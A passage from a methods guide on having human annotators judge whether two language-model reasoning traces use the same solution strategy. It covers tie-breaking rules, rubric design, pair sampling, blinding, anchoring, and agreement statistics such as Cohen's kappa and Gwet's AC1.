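Confidence ratings are easy to add to any of these scales. Yang and colleagues ask their coders for a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for weak evidence and 0.8 for fair confidence, and say that anything below 0.5 should be rare. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let volunteers choose low, medium or high. Three levels are probably enough, since the rating mainly serves to find the pairs that could have been judged either way and check whether the result holds if those judgments are reversed.

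A written reason helps show whether annotators disagree about what counts as the same strategy or whether one of them misread a solution. Suppose one annotator calls two tower solutions different because "A puts the spare cube on top and B splits by colour", and another calls them the same because "both divide factorials". They read the solutions the same way but disagree about the definition. If the second had written "both split by colour", one of them would have misread a solution. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro invite a one-sentence reason, and Sun and colleagues ask for a note when an annotator is torn. Yang and colleagues give their coders an output format with two confidence scores but no field for a reason, so anyone reviewing a disagreement has to reconstruct the reason from the solution.

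### Which way to break ties

Some pairs will be borderline under any definition. Sun and colleagues tell annotators who are unsure between two labels to choose the one that indicates a greater difference. Lee and colleagues instead tell their judge to merge solutions when the distinction between them is ambiguous or weakly supported.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 pairs clearly share a strategy, 30 clearly do not, and 20 are borderline. Labelling the borderline pairs "same" instead of "different" raises the share of pairs labelled "same" from 50% to 70%, even though the annotators read the solutions the same way.

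The rule can distort a comparison even more than it distorts a single rate. Suppose the method under test put both runs in the same group for 50 of the 100 pairs (within-group pairs) and in different groups for the other 50 (across-group pairs). If most of the borderline pairs are across-group, the numbers might be as follows.

| Pairs | Clearly same | Clearly different | Borderline | "Same" if ties merge | "Same" if ties split |
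|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 within-group | 35 | 10 | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| 50 across-group | 15 | 20 | 15 | 60% | 30% |
| All 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70% | 50% |

The splitting rule makes the method under test look twice as good, because the gap between the two kinds of pair is 40 points instead of 20.

Both published rules have a sensible motive. Sun and colleagues want to know whether a reader could rely on one trace instead of the other, so missing a difference is the worse mistake. They also use the labels mainly to rank pairs, and a lean towards "different" distorts a ranking less than a rate. Lee and colleagues were correcting a judge that too readily labelled traces as different. But because the rules differ, a "same" rate from one study can't be compared with one from the other, even if the definitions were identical.

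A good default is to resolve unclear cases against the conclusion that the researchers hope to draw. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead told volunteers to answer "no change of method" in edge cases, and their automatic labelling had the same default. They found changes in only about 6.3% of traces and concluded that changes are rare. They call the default conservative, but it favours that conclusion. It would be conservative if they were trying to show that models often change method.

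Tie-breaking rules also raise agreement between annotators. In the example, two annotators without a rule might each toss a coin on the 20 borderline pairs. They would match on about ten of these and on all 80 clear ones, so they would agree on about 90% of pairs. If both recognised the borderline pairs and followed the same rule, they would agree on all 100. This gain is useful, but it doesn't mean that the borderline solutions have become easier to classify.

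### Lee and colleagues' human study

Lee and colleagues gave their human annotators a forced choice and no tie-breaking rule, so the annotators' agreement gives some idea of how often people disagree when the rubric leaves borderline pairs to their judgment.

The pairs came from 20 problems in MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions. For each candidate problem, three models wrote 32 solutions each. The team removed solutions with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning and labeled the rest by approach. They kept a problem only if one model's solutions supplied two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches, which gave 80 pairs. The 17 annotators, all unpaid graduate students, did not see the team's labels, and each judged between nine and ten pairs on average.

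Overall agreement was 80%, but it varied by type of problem: 91% for intermediate algebra, 67% for geometry and 67% for counting and probability. The paper does not give the number of pairs of each type, but every problem contributed four pairs, so the percentages imply that intermediate algebra had 44 pairs, with agreement on 40. One of the other two types had 12 pairs, with agreement on 8, and the other had 24, with agreement on 16, but it isn't clear which was which.

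One of the 67% figures depends on three problems and the other on six. The contrast with algebra is fairly large, but a few awkward problems could account for much of it. If the contrast is real, judgments on questions like the tower problem are less reliable. Half of the pairs were meant to be the same, so two people guessing at random would match about half the time, and 67% is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

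The 16 disagreements may also understate the number of borderline pairs. If the annotators always agreed on clear pairs and guessed at random on the others, 16 disagreements would imply about 32 borderline pairs, or 40% of the set. Some disagreements were probably mistakes, which would lower this estimate. The team settled the 16 disagreements themselves, so for a fifth of the pairs the final "human" label is effectively the view of the people who wrote the definition.

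Agreement on randomly drawn pairs could well be lower, because the selection favoured clear cases at two stages. A language model had already confirmed that each candidate problem had at least three distinct, workable approaches. The team then kept a problem only if they could sort its solutions. Solutions without clear boundaries between them, such as the matching, the hybrid and the casework, are hard to sort, so problems with many of them were more likely to be dropped. Removing faulty reasoning also excluded muddled solutions that a random draw would include.

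If a model nearly always solved the towers by casework, most random pairs of its traces would be near-copies, and annotators would easily agree on them. The overall percentage of agreement could then rise even though agreement on the pairs that need thought had fallen.

### Traces that try several methods

Long traces often don't follow a single strategy, so their rubric can't assume one, as a rubric for short, tidy solutions can. Even among the short solutions that Yang and colleagues requested, one changes strategy partway through. On a problem about two overlapping triangles in a hexagon, Claude Opus 4.6 begins by adding the areas of the two triangles and subtracting the area of their union. It gets a corner triangle of area zero, redoes it, and then notices that the whole calculation is circular. It switches to subtracting three corners from one triangle, reaches the correct answer, and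 starts to check it with a coordinate formula. Yang and colleagues present this as a case in which a correct answer does not make the strategy valid.

An annotator who has to give such a trace a single label could go by the first attempt, the longest attempt, or the one that yields the answer. For example, a trace for the tower problem might start by calculating 9! / (2! 3! 4!) = 1,260, then drop the idea because the towers are only eight cubes high. It might then try inclusion-exclusion for two pages without managing to count the towers that break two limits. Finally, it might split by the colour of the unused cube and add 280, 420 and 560. This trace belongs with the matching if the annotator goes by the first attempt, with inclusion-exclusion if they go by the longest, and with the casework if they go by the one that yields the answer.

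When a trace tries several methods, which one should count as its strategy depends on what the label is for. To judge whether two runs support each other's answer, annotators should label the method that the answer rests on, because a mistake in an abandoned attempt doesn't affect the answer. The first attempt is more useful for studying which idea a model reaches for, and a study of a model's whole range should record every method tried. Length is the weakest basis for the label, because a method may take up most of a trace only because it went badly. Annotators who skim are likely to use length anyway unless the rubric rules it out.

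The method behind an answer is sometimes impossible to identify, as in most of the wrong traces from the counting task described earlier. A rubric that covers wrong answers therefore needs a "method cannot be identified" option.

Before annotators can apply any of these rules, they have to notice that a trace has changed method. In a study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, volunteers were told to answer yes if the model switched methods, such as from completing the square to factoring, and no if it only fixed arithmetic or added detail. Words like "wait" or "recheck" alone did not count as a change. Even with this rubric and worked examples, pairs of volunteers agreed on only 70% of 20 traces, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.42.

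Part of the difficulty may be that the rubric has two versions. Unlike the volunteers' version, the one for the language model that labelled most of the traces also counts a new candidate answer or a resolved contradiction as a change. It would therefore count a change when a model discards a wrong answer and finds another by the same method. The low rate of changes, 6.3%, may not hold for current reasoning models, because the models in this study were small and, on mathematics problems, had at most 750 tokens in which to change their approach.

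*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) reports difficulty with the same boundary. Three small language models assigned each sentence of a trace to one of six behaviours. Agreement was good overall, with a kappa of 0.72, but the disagreements were concentrated between strategy shifting, in which the reasoning model abandons or replaces its approach, and self-correction, in which it fixes a specific error. One reason may be that the sample phrases in the two definitions are similar: "Actually, this won't work because..." for a shift and "No, that's wrong because..." for a correction.

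When a model writes "No, that's wrong", its next step usually shows whether it has changed strategy. Suppose it is counting the towers case by case and divides by 4! for the green cubes in the case where a green cube is left out. It then notices a problem and writes that sentence. If it replaces 4! with 3! and gets 560, it has corrected an error within the casework. If it abandons the cases and puts the unused cube on top of the tower, it has changed strategy. Annotators should therefore compare the main idea before and after the sentence, and use the sentence only as a sign of where to look. They need to see enough of the trace to make this comparison. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cut traces off at 4,096 characters, which is harmless for short traces but could hide the deciding method in a long one.

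### A rubric for the tower problem

The rubric below is for deciding whether two runs that gave the same answer to the tower problem support each other. Wrongly calling two solutions different is the worse mistake here, because it makes the answer look better supported than it is. Annotators who are torn therefore choose "same" and record low confidence. They use "cannot tell" only when the traces contain nothing they can compare.

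1. Question: do the two solutions reach their answer by the same main idea?
2. In each trace, find the method that the final answer rests on. Disregard abandoned attempts. If a second method only checks the answer, mention it in your reason but do not judge by it.
3. Look at how the solution deals with the limited supply of cubes. It might put the unused cube on top, take each possible unused colour in turn, or ignore the limits and correct for them later.
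4. Ignore wording, notation, the order of the cases, the amount of detail and slips in arithmetic.
5. Examples:
   - The matching and the hybrid are the same, because both rely on each tower giving exactly one ordering of nine cubes.
   - The casework and the generating function are the same, because the three terms of the polynomial are the three cases.
   - The casework and inclusion-exclusion are different, because only the casework asks which colour is left over.
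6. Answer "same", "different" or "cannot tell". Use "cannot tell" only if an answer does not follow from any method in its trace.
7. If you are torn between "same" and "different", choose "same".
8. Give your confidence as high or low. Use low whenever you were torn.
9. In one sentence, name the main idea of each solution.

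## Choosing the pairs and hiding what annotators should not know

Once the rubric is written, a researcher has to choose which pairs of solutions annotators will read and what to remove from the solutions beforehand. The chosen pairs make up the pair pack. A separate file, called the hidden key, records where each pair came from and is never shown to annotators.

Annotators can read only a small share of the possible pairs. Suppose a model attempts the tower problem 64 times and 50 of the runs reach 1,260. Those 50 runs alone form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, while Lee and colleagues gave their annotators 80 pairs from 20 problems.

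### Choosing problems and runs

If a problem has only one sensible method, every pair of correct solutions shares it, and the verdicts tell the researcher nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore filter their problems in four steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solves the problem 16 times. They drop the problem if fewer than a fifth of the attempts succeed, or if the solutions average under 300 tokens.
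2. GPT-5.2 proposes four approaches.
3. Qwen3-4B tries each approach eight times. An approach survives if at least one attempt is correct.
4. GPT-5.2 checks whether the surviving approaches really differ. The problem stays if at least three do.

The filter kept 9 of 1,319 grade-school word problems (0.7%) from GSM8K, 2,469 of 7,500 problems (32.9%) from MATH, and 328 of 675 (48.6%) from the harder OlympiadBench. Lee and colleagues conclude that harder problems more often allow several approaches. This is plausible, but the filter's first step, a 300-token minimum, probably exaggerates the trend because it removes problems with short solutions, and grade-school problems tend to have short solutions.

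The definition of a strategy also affects which problems pass the filter. The tower problem passes if GPT-5.2 treats the matching, the casework and inclusion-exclusion as three approaches. If it merged the last two, as Yang and colleagues did, the problem would need another approach to pass. The annotators' verdicts cover only problems that passed, and two-thirds of MATH did not. Solutions to ordinary MATH problems therefore probably share a strategy more often than solutions to those that passed.

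Lee et al. and Sun et al. then keep only correct runs. A researcher who wants to know whether wrong answers share a method can instead pair runs that gave the same wrong answer.

### Matching pairs on difficulty and length

Suppose a grouping method under test has sorted the 50 correct tower runs into groups of 30, 15 and 5. There are 550 within-group pairs and 675 across-group pairs. The largest group supplies 435 of the 550, or 79%, so a random draw of within-group pairs would mostly test that one group. Drawing a fixed number of pairs from each group avoids this.

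When the pairs come from several problems, differences in difficulty can make a useless grouping method look good. Suppose 90% of the pairs from an easy problem share a strategy and 30% of the pairs from a hard one do, regardless of how the runs are grouped. If 40 of the 50 within-group pairs come from the easy problem and 40 of the 50 across-group pairs come from the hard one, then 78% of the within-group pairs share a strategy and only 42% of the across-group pairs do, simply because the two sets contain different proportions of easy and hard pairs.

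The remedy is to draw both kinds of pair in the same proportions from every problem, as Lee and colleagues did with pairs they had labelled themselves. They also took all the pairs for a given problem from one model's solutions, so differences in style between models can't reveal which kind a pair is.

Length needs a separate check because two runs at one problem can differ greatly in length, and readers react to it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, people who compared two responses preferred the longer one 60.2% of the time. The longer responses may have been better, and choosing the better response is a different task from comparing strategies. Still, annotators can see that a one-page trace differs from a ten-page trace before reading either. Chen and colleagues therefore chose across-group pairs that matched their within-group pairs in length.

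### Three ways to sample

The right sample depends on what the researchers want to test. Chen and colleagues wanted to test a grouping method, so they sampled within-group and across-group pairs and compared how often annotators called each kind the same. The overall share of "same" verdicts means little in this design because it depends on how many pairs of each kind the researchers chose. Across-group pairs made up an average of 76.6% of the pairs of correct runs in their main data, but only 31 of the 77 pairs (40%) given to annotators. If annotators hypothetically called 80% of within-group pairs and 50% of across-group pairs the same, the overall share would be 68% in this sample and 57% in a random one.

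Lee and colleagues needed enough same-approach and different-approach pairs to test similarity scores and a language-model judge against human labels. They ensured this by balancing the set using their own labels, which they hid from the annotators. This fixed the share of same-approach pairs at about half before annotation began, so the set can't be used to estimate how often a model repeats an approach.

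Sun and colleagues wanted to know which of two similarity scores more closely matches human judgement. The first, holistic similarity, treats each response as a whole. A program called an encoder turns each response into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The second, structural similarity, splits both traces into steps, matches each step to the most similar step in the other trace, and averages the similarities of the matched steps.

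They divided the available pairs into thirds by holistic similarity and into thirds by structural score, then drew pairs from each of the nine resulting cells. If they had taken only pairs with high holistic similarity and varied the structural score, the sampling would have made holistic similarity fail the test, because a score that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything.

The standard formula for this effect shows its size. If the true correlation is r, and the sample has only a fraction u of the usual spread in the score, the expected correlation is

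ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If a similarity measure had half its usual spread in a sample, a correlation of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.21. In Sun and colleagues' samples, structural similarity had 102% and 104% of its spread among all eligible pairs, and holistic similarity had 90% and 89%. At 90%, a correlation of 0.40 would shrink only to 0.37, so the sampling did not seriously disadvantage holistic similarity.

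### What a "same" verdict is worth

The mix of pairs in the pack determines how much annotators' mistakes matter. Suppose annotators say "same" for 90% of the pairs that share a strategy by the study's definition and for 20% of the pairs that don't. For a pack of 1,000 pairs, the results would be as follows.

| Truly same pairs | Correct "same" verdicts | Mistaken "same" verdicts | Share of "same" verdicts that are right | Share of "different" verdicts that are right |
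|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 95% | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% | 89% |
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 53% | 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% | 99% |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row. In a balanced pack, where half the pairs share a strategy, four out of five "same" verdicts are right, but if only a fifth of the pairs share one, slightly more than half of those verdicts are right.

In a random draw, the share of pairs that truly follow the same strategy depends on how evenly the model spreads its runs over strategies. If it uses them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two runs share a strategy with probability p₁² + p₂² + .... A model that uses the matching, the casework and inclusion-exclusion equally often gives 33% same pairs. If training leaves it using the casework in 90% of runs and the matching in the rest, the share rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. The annotators in the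 example would report 43% before training and 77% after, so their mistakes would make a 49-point rise look like a 34-point one.

A researcher who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for this:

true share = (observed share − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20).

In the third row of the table, annotators call 34% of the pairs the same, and the formula recovers the true rate, 20%. But the error rates it uses have to be estimated from pairs with trusted labels. If those pairs are mostly clear cases, the estimates will be too low for borderline pairs.

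The mix of pairs may also change how annotators judge. Most of the evidence comes from people looking for rare targets in images, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies where the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% only because targets became rarer. Their ability to detect targets mostly stayed the same, but they required more evidence before reporting one.

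Without feedback, the effect can reverse, and people sometimes widen a category that has become rare to include milder cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which concerns cancerous blood cells, also describes both directions and how feedback influences which one occurs. Annotators who compare strategies usually get no feedback, so if nearly all their pairs share a strategy, they might start labeling pairs with small differences "different". This is a guess from a distant task, and Caruso and colleagues note that in several realistic search tasks the absence of feedback removed the usual effect without reversing it. Still, it is a reason to avoid very lopsided packs and to give practice pairs, which often come with feedback, roughly the same mix as the pack.

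### The finished file

Long traces usually need shortening, but a simple cut-off can hide the deciding method. Chen and colleagues showed annotators at most 15,000 characters of each trace, taking 5,000 each from the start, middle and end and marking the gaps. The median trace in their main data had 7,578 tokens, so at three to four characters per token, annotators would see between half and two-thirds of it.

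For the tower trace that tries three methods in turn, the three excerpts would probably show all three attempts, though a switch could fall in a gap between excerpts. Shortening also usefully makes all traces over the limit the same length. Summaries by a language model would be even shorter, but they would determine what counts as the main idea before the annotator saw anything.

Each pair also needs an identifier that links it to the hidden key without telling annotators anything meaningful about the pair, as "within-07" would. Chen and colleagues computed a 12-character code from the problem and the two run numbers. They sorted the run numbers first, so a pair gets the same code whichever trace comes first, and the team can match verdicts from later passes.

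The annotators' file for the tower problem would hold the code, the problem, the two shortened traces labeled A and B, and the blank answer fields. The key would hold the code, the run numbers, the model, the groups, any scores, the original lengths and a note of which run became A.

### What to hide and how it leaks

Removing a label from the file does not always hide the information.

| What to hide | How it could sway annotators | How it can still leak |
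|---|---|---|
| Group labels | They may search an across-group pair for a difference until they find one | File names, or a file that lists all within-group pairs first |
| Similarity scores | They may read a high score as a hint to answer "same" | Pairs sorted by score |
| The model's name | They may expect a model to repeat itself | Typical headings, phrases or layout |
| Correctness | They may take a mistake for a change of method | Two different final answers |
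| Earlier answers | They may repeat a verdict instead of judging again | Memory of an unusual pair |
| The hypothesis | They may lean towards the result the team wants | Recruitment messages and consent forms |

Researchers can't hide the hypothesis completely, because volunteers have a right to know what they are contributing to. Lee and colleagues told annotators that the labels would be used for research on evaluating the diversity of language models' mathematical reasoning. Sun and colleagues recruited volunteers from their own academic and professional networks and also explained the study's purpose to them. Chen and colleagues used outside annotators who did not know the hypothesis. A reasonable compromise is to tell annotators the topic but not which result the team expects.

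Removing clues about who wrote a text can itself bias a comparison. *LLM-REVal* (2025) studied whether language models favour papers by language models when they act as reviewers. Its annotators compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who wrote them, and the team removed figures, appendices and references to hide clues about authorship. The team acknowledges that this may have made some papers seem less complete, especially those by humans, which would have biased the comparison.

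Changing the format of traces, for instance by putting every formula and heading in the same plain style, is safer than removing content. Some differences will remain, as in Sun and colleagues' study, where each pair had one English trace and no formatting could hide which one it was. A researcher can check for leaks by trying to predict the hidden labels from length and layout alone. If the predictions are better than chance, annotators could have picked up the same clues.

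### The order of pairs and the order within a pair

Researchers need to randomise the order in which annotators see the pairs and, separately, which trace in each pair comes first.

The order of the pairs matters because earlier pairs can affect how an annotator judges later ones. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and one noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and scored the next texts lower. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about images of skin lesions, reports that the mix of cases in one block persistently affected later decisions. An annotator who has just read ten near-identical casework solutions could easily see the hybrid solution as a new strategy.

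Random order keeps this influence from falling mainly on one kind of pair, but does not remove it. The Estonian team gave each annotator a different random order, which may explain some of the differences between their scores. Chen and colleagues gave both annotators the same random order. That makes the verdicts easier to compare, but a run of similar pairs could shift both annotators' standards at the same point and inflate their agreement.

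The order within a pair matters if annotators treat the first trace as the standard and check the second against it. Order has a large effect on some language-model judges. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. They chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second both times in 4.2%. Those judges were picking the better response, and a same-or-different question gives less room for a preference for one position.

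The usual solution is to toss a coin for each pair to decide which trace comes first, but with 60 pairs this gives a split of 35 to 25 or worse about one time in four. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two prompting methods and put each first in exactly 50 of 100 pairs. The methods produced reasoning traces for Avalon, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents, and two annotators chose the better trace in each pair. The annotators did not know which method had produced each trace, what a language-model judge had chosen, or who the opponents were.

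The judge, by contrast, always saw the same method first. It chose the method shown second in 63.9% of all pairs. A preference for the second position can't explain much of that result, because the two annotators agreed with the judge on 96 and 97 of the 100 pairs.

The order of the questions on the form may matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which the share of tweets labelled as hate speech or offensive language changed depending on which of the two questions came first. The simplest precaution is to put the main question first and use the same form for everyone.

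### Approving a label that is already there

Some projects do the opposite of blinding and ask annotators to check a model's verdict. The FaithBench project's *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* describe one such task. A model answers a question that comes with a hint at a wrong answer, and a judge model labels steps in the trace by whether they are honest about the hint's influence. Annotators see each step with the judge's label and mark the label "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". The guidelines also tell them that the aim is to assess the judge's precision, the share of its labels that are right, and that this is crucial for the reliability of the dataset.

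Reviewing labels measures precision directly, but it invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, many about vaccines, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, and others saw none.

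The majority labels of annotators who did not see GPT-4's suggestions included 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% for annotators who did. The suggestions also made the same model look more accurate. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Annotators who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to rate them.

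*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) provides some evidence for showing annotators a model's labels. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments, then labelled fragments without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to visible labels. With two annotators and so few fragments, this is much weaker evidence than the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, though visible labels may save time on some tasks.

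Anchoring seems likely to affect strategy comparisons, because borderline pairs have several plausible answers, like the task Schroeder and colleagues chose. An annotator who sees the label "same" next to the matching and casework solutions can easily find a reason to agree, since the two are closely related.

Hiding a judge's verdicts from the annotators who check it is not difficult. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator marked whether the source document supported each of 492 sentences from 100 summaries, without seeing any model's verdict. The team then compared these labels with those of several judges. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29%. FaithBench could do the same by asking annotators to choose a label for each step.

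Researchers who want the model's help can reveal its answer after annotators have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order, and the model's labels included some cases that people had missed, such as a complaint that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. With this order, researchers can still use the annotators' independent labels to evaluate the model.

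The amount of work each answer requires can also bias annotators. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, they accepted more wrong figures. People with a favourable view of AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics.

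Blind forms can have the same problem. On Sun and colleagues' form, "same" is the quickest answer because it needs no difference tags. Their tie-breaking rule works against this, but nobody knows whether the two effects cancel. Asking for a one-sentence reason after every answer would make the effort each answer takes more equal.

### Sun and colleagues' human study

Sun and colleagues used traces that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in several languages for multiple-choice academic questions, yes-or-no commonsense questions, and quantitative science problems. They kept pairs in which both answers were correct and both traces had at least two steps, and they removed repeated questions. That left 1,178 eligible English-Spanish pairs. They drew 60 English-Spanish and 60 English-Chinese pairs from the nine-cell grid, alternating among the three question sets.

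Each language pair had its own four bilingual annotators, and at least two of them judged each item. They saw the question, the shared answer and the two traces, labeled A and B in random order. They did not see the similarity scores, which were kept in a hidden key. When the English-Chinese group returned for a second batch, Sun and colleagues asked them to apply the same standard as before without rereading their earlier answers.

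Sun and colleagues coded "same" as 2, "partially different" as 1 and "substantially different" as 0, then computed the Spearman correlation between the ratings and each score. Spearman correlation compares rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, with 0 meaning no relation.

| Score | English-Chinese | English-Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (matching steps) | 0.37 | 0.44 |
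| Order of the matching steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Holistic similarity (whole response) | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The ratings followed the step-level (structural) scores moderately well but had no detectable relation to the whole-response (holistic) scores. Sun and colleagues also tested the gap between these two relationships directly, because one positive result and one null result don't show that two scores differ, especially in a sample of 60. The gap was 0.44 for English-Chinese and 0.41 for English-Spanish, and gaps that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007 in both cases). The ratings could still be weakly related to holistic similarity, since the 95% interval for English-Spanish runs from −0.21 to 0.26.

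The mean ratings follow the same pattern. Among the English-Spanish pairs, the mean rose from 0.92 in the lowest third by structural similarity to 1.28 in the middle third and 1.65 in the highest. When the pairs were grouped by holistic similarity instead, the means from the lowest third to the highest were 1.31, 1.24 and 1.30.

The difference tags help explain what annotators responded to. In the English-Spanish set, tags for missing content, level of detail and order were three to four times as common in the third of pairs with the lowest structural similarity as in the third with the highest. Some of this gap arises because pairs rated "same" have no tags and were more common in the highest third. But the wording tag hardly changed across the thirds (21%, 19% and 17%), so the gap in the other tags probably reflects real differences in content.

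To check whether the side affected the ratings, Sun and colleagues compared pairs in which the non-English trace was A with pairs in which it was B. The mean ratings were 1.29 and 1.28, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. With 30 pairs in each group and a reported standard deviation of about 0.47, the difference would be uncertain by roughly 0.24 either way.

The other check compared how strictly the two groups of annotators judged. If the English-Chinese group had been stricter, comparing the two language pairs would have been misleading. Both groups therefore also judged the same 12 anchor pairs, in which both traces were in English. Their mean ratings were 1.36 and 1.31, and they answered "same" 34% and 36% of the time. Adding a few shared pairs is an easy precaution whenever different people judge different parts of a pack. Twelve pairs are too few for a precise comparison,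 though, and the 95% interval for the difference in mean ratings runs from −0.19 to 0.29. English pairs also can't show whether the groups were equally strict when one trace was in Chinese or Spanish.

The study, which covers one model and two language pairs, supports using structural similarity as a rough guide to what readers notice. It is weaker evidence about strategy, meaning the main idea, because the rubric also counts missing steps and a different order as differences. Two casework solutions to the tower problem could get a low rating if one skipped a step.

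## Measuring agreement between annotators

Percentage agreement is easy to calculate but hard to interpret alone, because two people who answered at random would also agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-level agreement gives a kappa of 0, and kappa is negative if the annotators agree less often than chance would predict.

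### One table by hand

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge 80 pairs of solutions.

| | Ben: same | Ben: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: same | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Ana: different | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

They agree on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. Each of them answers "same" half the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would answer "same" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would answer "different" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Then

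kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Lee and colleagues found 80% agreement on their 80 pairs, which would correspond to about the same kappa if their annotators used the two labels about equally often.

A kappa from 80 pairs is not very precise. If the pairs are independent, its standard error is roughly

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 80) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.089,

which gives a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Two studies of this size could report kappas of 0.50 and 0.70 by luck, even if their annotators were equally consistent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs.

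### When nearly every verdict is "same"

If a model solves nearly every problem in one way, most verdicts will be "same", and kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most pairs. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 34 of 36 pairs "same" and two "different", but have no "different" pair in common. They agree on 32 of the 36 pairs (89%), yet Cohen's kappa is about −0.06, because their labels would produce slightly more agreement than that by chance.

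| | Ben: same | Ben: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: same | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Ana: different | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 2 | 36 |

They agree on 32 pairs, or 89%. But chance agreement is (34/36)² + (2/36)² = 0.895, so

kappa = (0.889 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895) = −0.06.

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. The low kappa makes sense because Ana and Ben agree that most pairs share a strategy but never agree on a pair that doesn't, so the table contains no evidence that they can tell the two kinds apart. However, with only four "different" verdicts between them, there is also very little evidence that they can't. With these totals, kappa can take only three values: −0.06 if none of their "different" verdicts coincide, 0.47 if one does and 1 if both do. Changing the verdict on one or two pairs could move kappa from the bottom of this range to around the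 middle.

If one annotator always answers "same", observed and chance agreement are equal, so kappa is 0 unless the other annotator also always answers "same", in which case the formula gives 0/0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about harms from AI, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for geographic data and agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the published kappa is 0.00 for both. The zero for 14 out of 14 must be a convention for 0/0, because perfect agreement otherwise gives a kappa of 1.

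### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for such cases, a coefficient with the same form as kappa but a different chance term. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that annotators classify textbook cases with little error and guess only on the hard ones, so chance agreement can occur only on those. Kappa's chance term describes annotators who guess on every item, each choosing labels at their usual rates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this the "always guess" model and repeats the criticism that nobody annotates this way.

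Gwet's chance term has two parts. With two labels, a random guess matches the other annotator half the time. Nobody knows how many items involved guessing, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the annotators used the labels. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "same" verdicts. Multiplying the two parts gives 2p(1 − p). For the 36 pairs, p is 0.944, so the estimated share of guessed pairs is 21%, the chance term is 0.105, and

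AC1 = (0.889 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105) = 0.88.

AC1's weak point is its estimate of how often annotators guess. If half the verdicts are "same", then 4p(1 − p) is 1, which would mean that the annotators guessed on every pair. But Lee and colleagues chose their pairs to make the pack balanced, so the even split is not evidence of guessing. In a balanced pack AC1 equals kappa, so the choice between them matters only when the labels are skewed.

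Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise a more basic objection. If two annotators each independently label a share p of items positive, 2p(1 − p) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and at a fixed level of agreement it rises as the labels become more skewed. In their example, two annotators each label 90% of items positive. Their negative labels can cover at most 20% of the items, so they must agree on at least 80%. At 80% agreement, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

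Ana and Ben are in this position. They agree on 32 of 36 pairs, the lowest agreement possible for two people who each answer "different" twice, yet their AC1 is 0.88. If they had assigned their verdicts at random at the same rates, AC1 would also average about 0.88.

Gwet's position still has some merit, because kappa can change a lot even when the annotators' skill does not. The table below shows this for two annotators who make independent errors and have the same error rates as in the earlier example, where each answers "same" on 90% of pairs that share a strategy and 20% of pairs that don't.

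| Pairs that truly share a strategy | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
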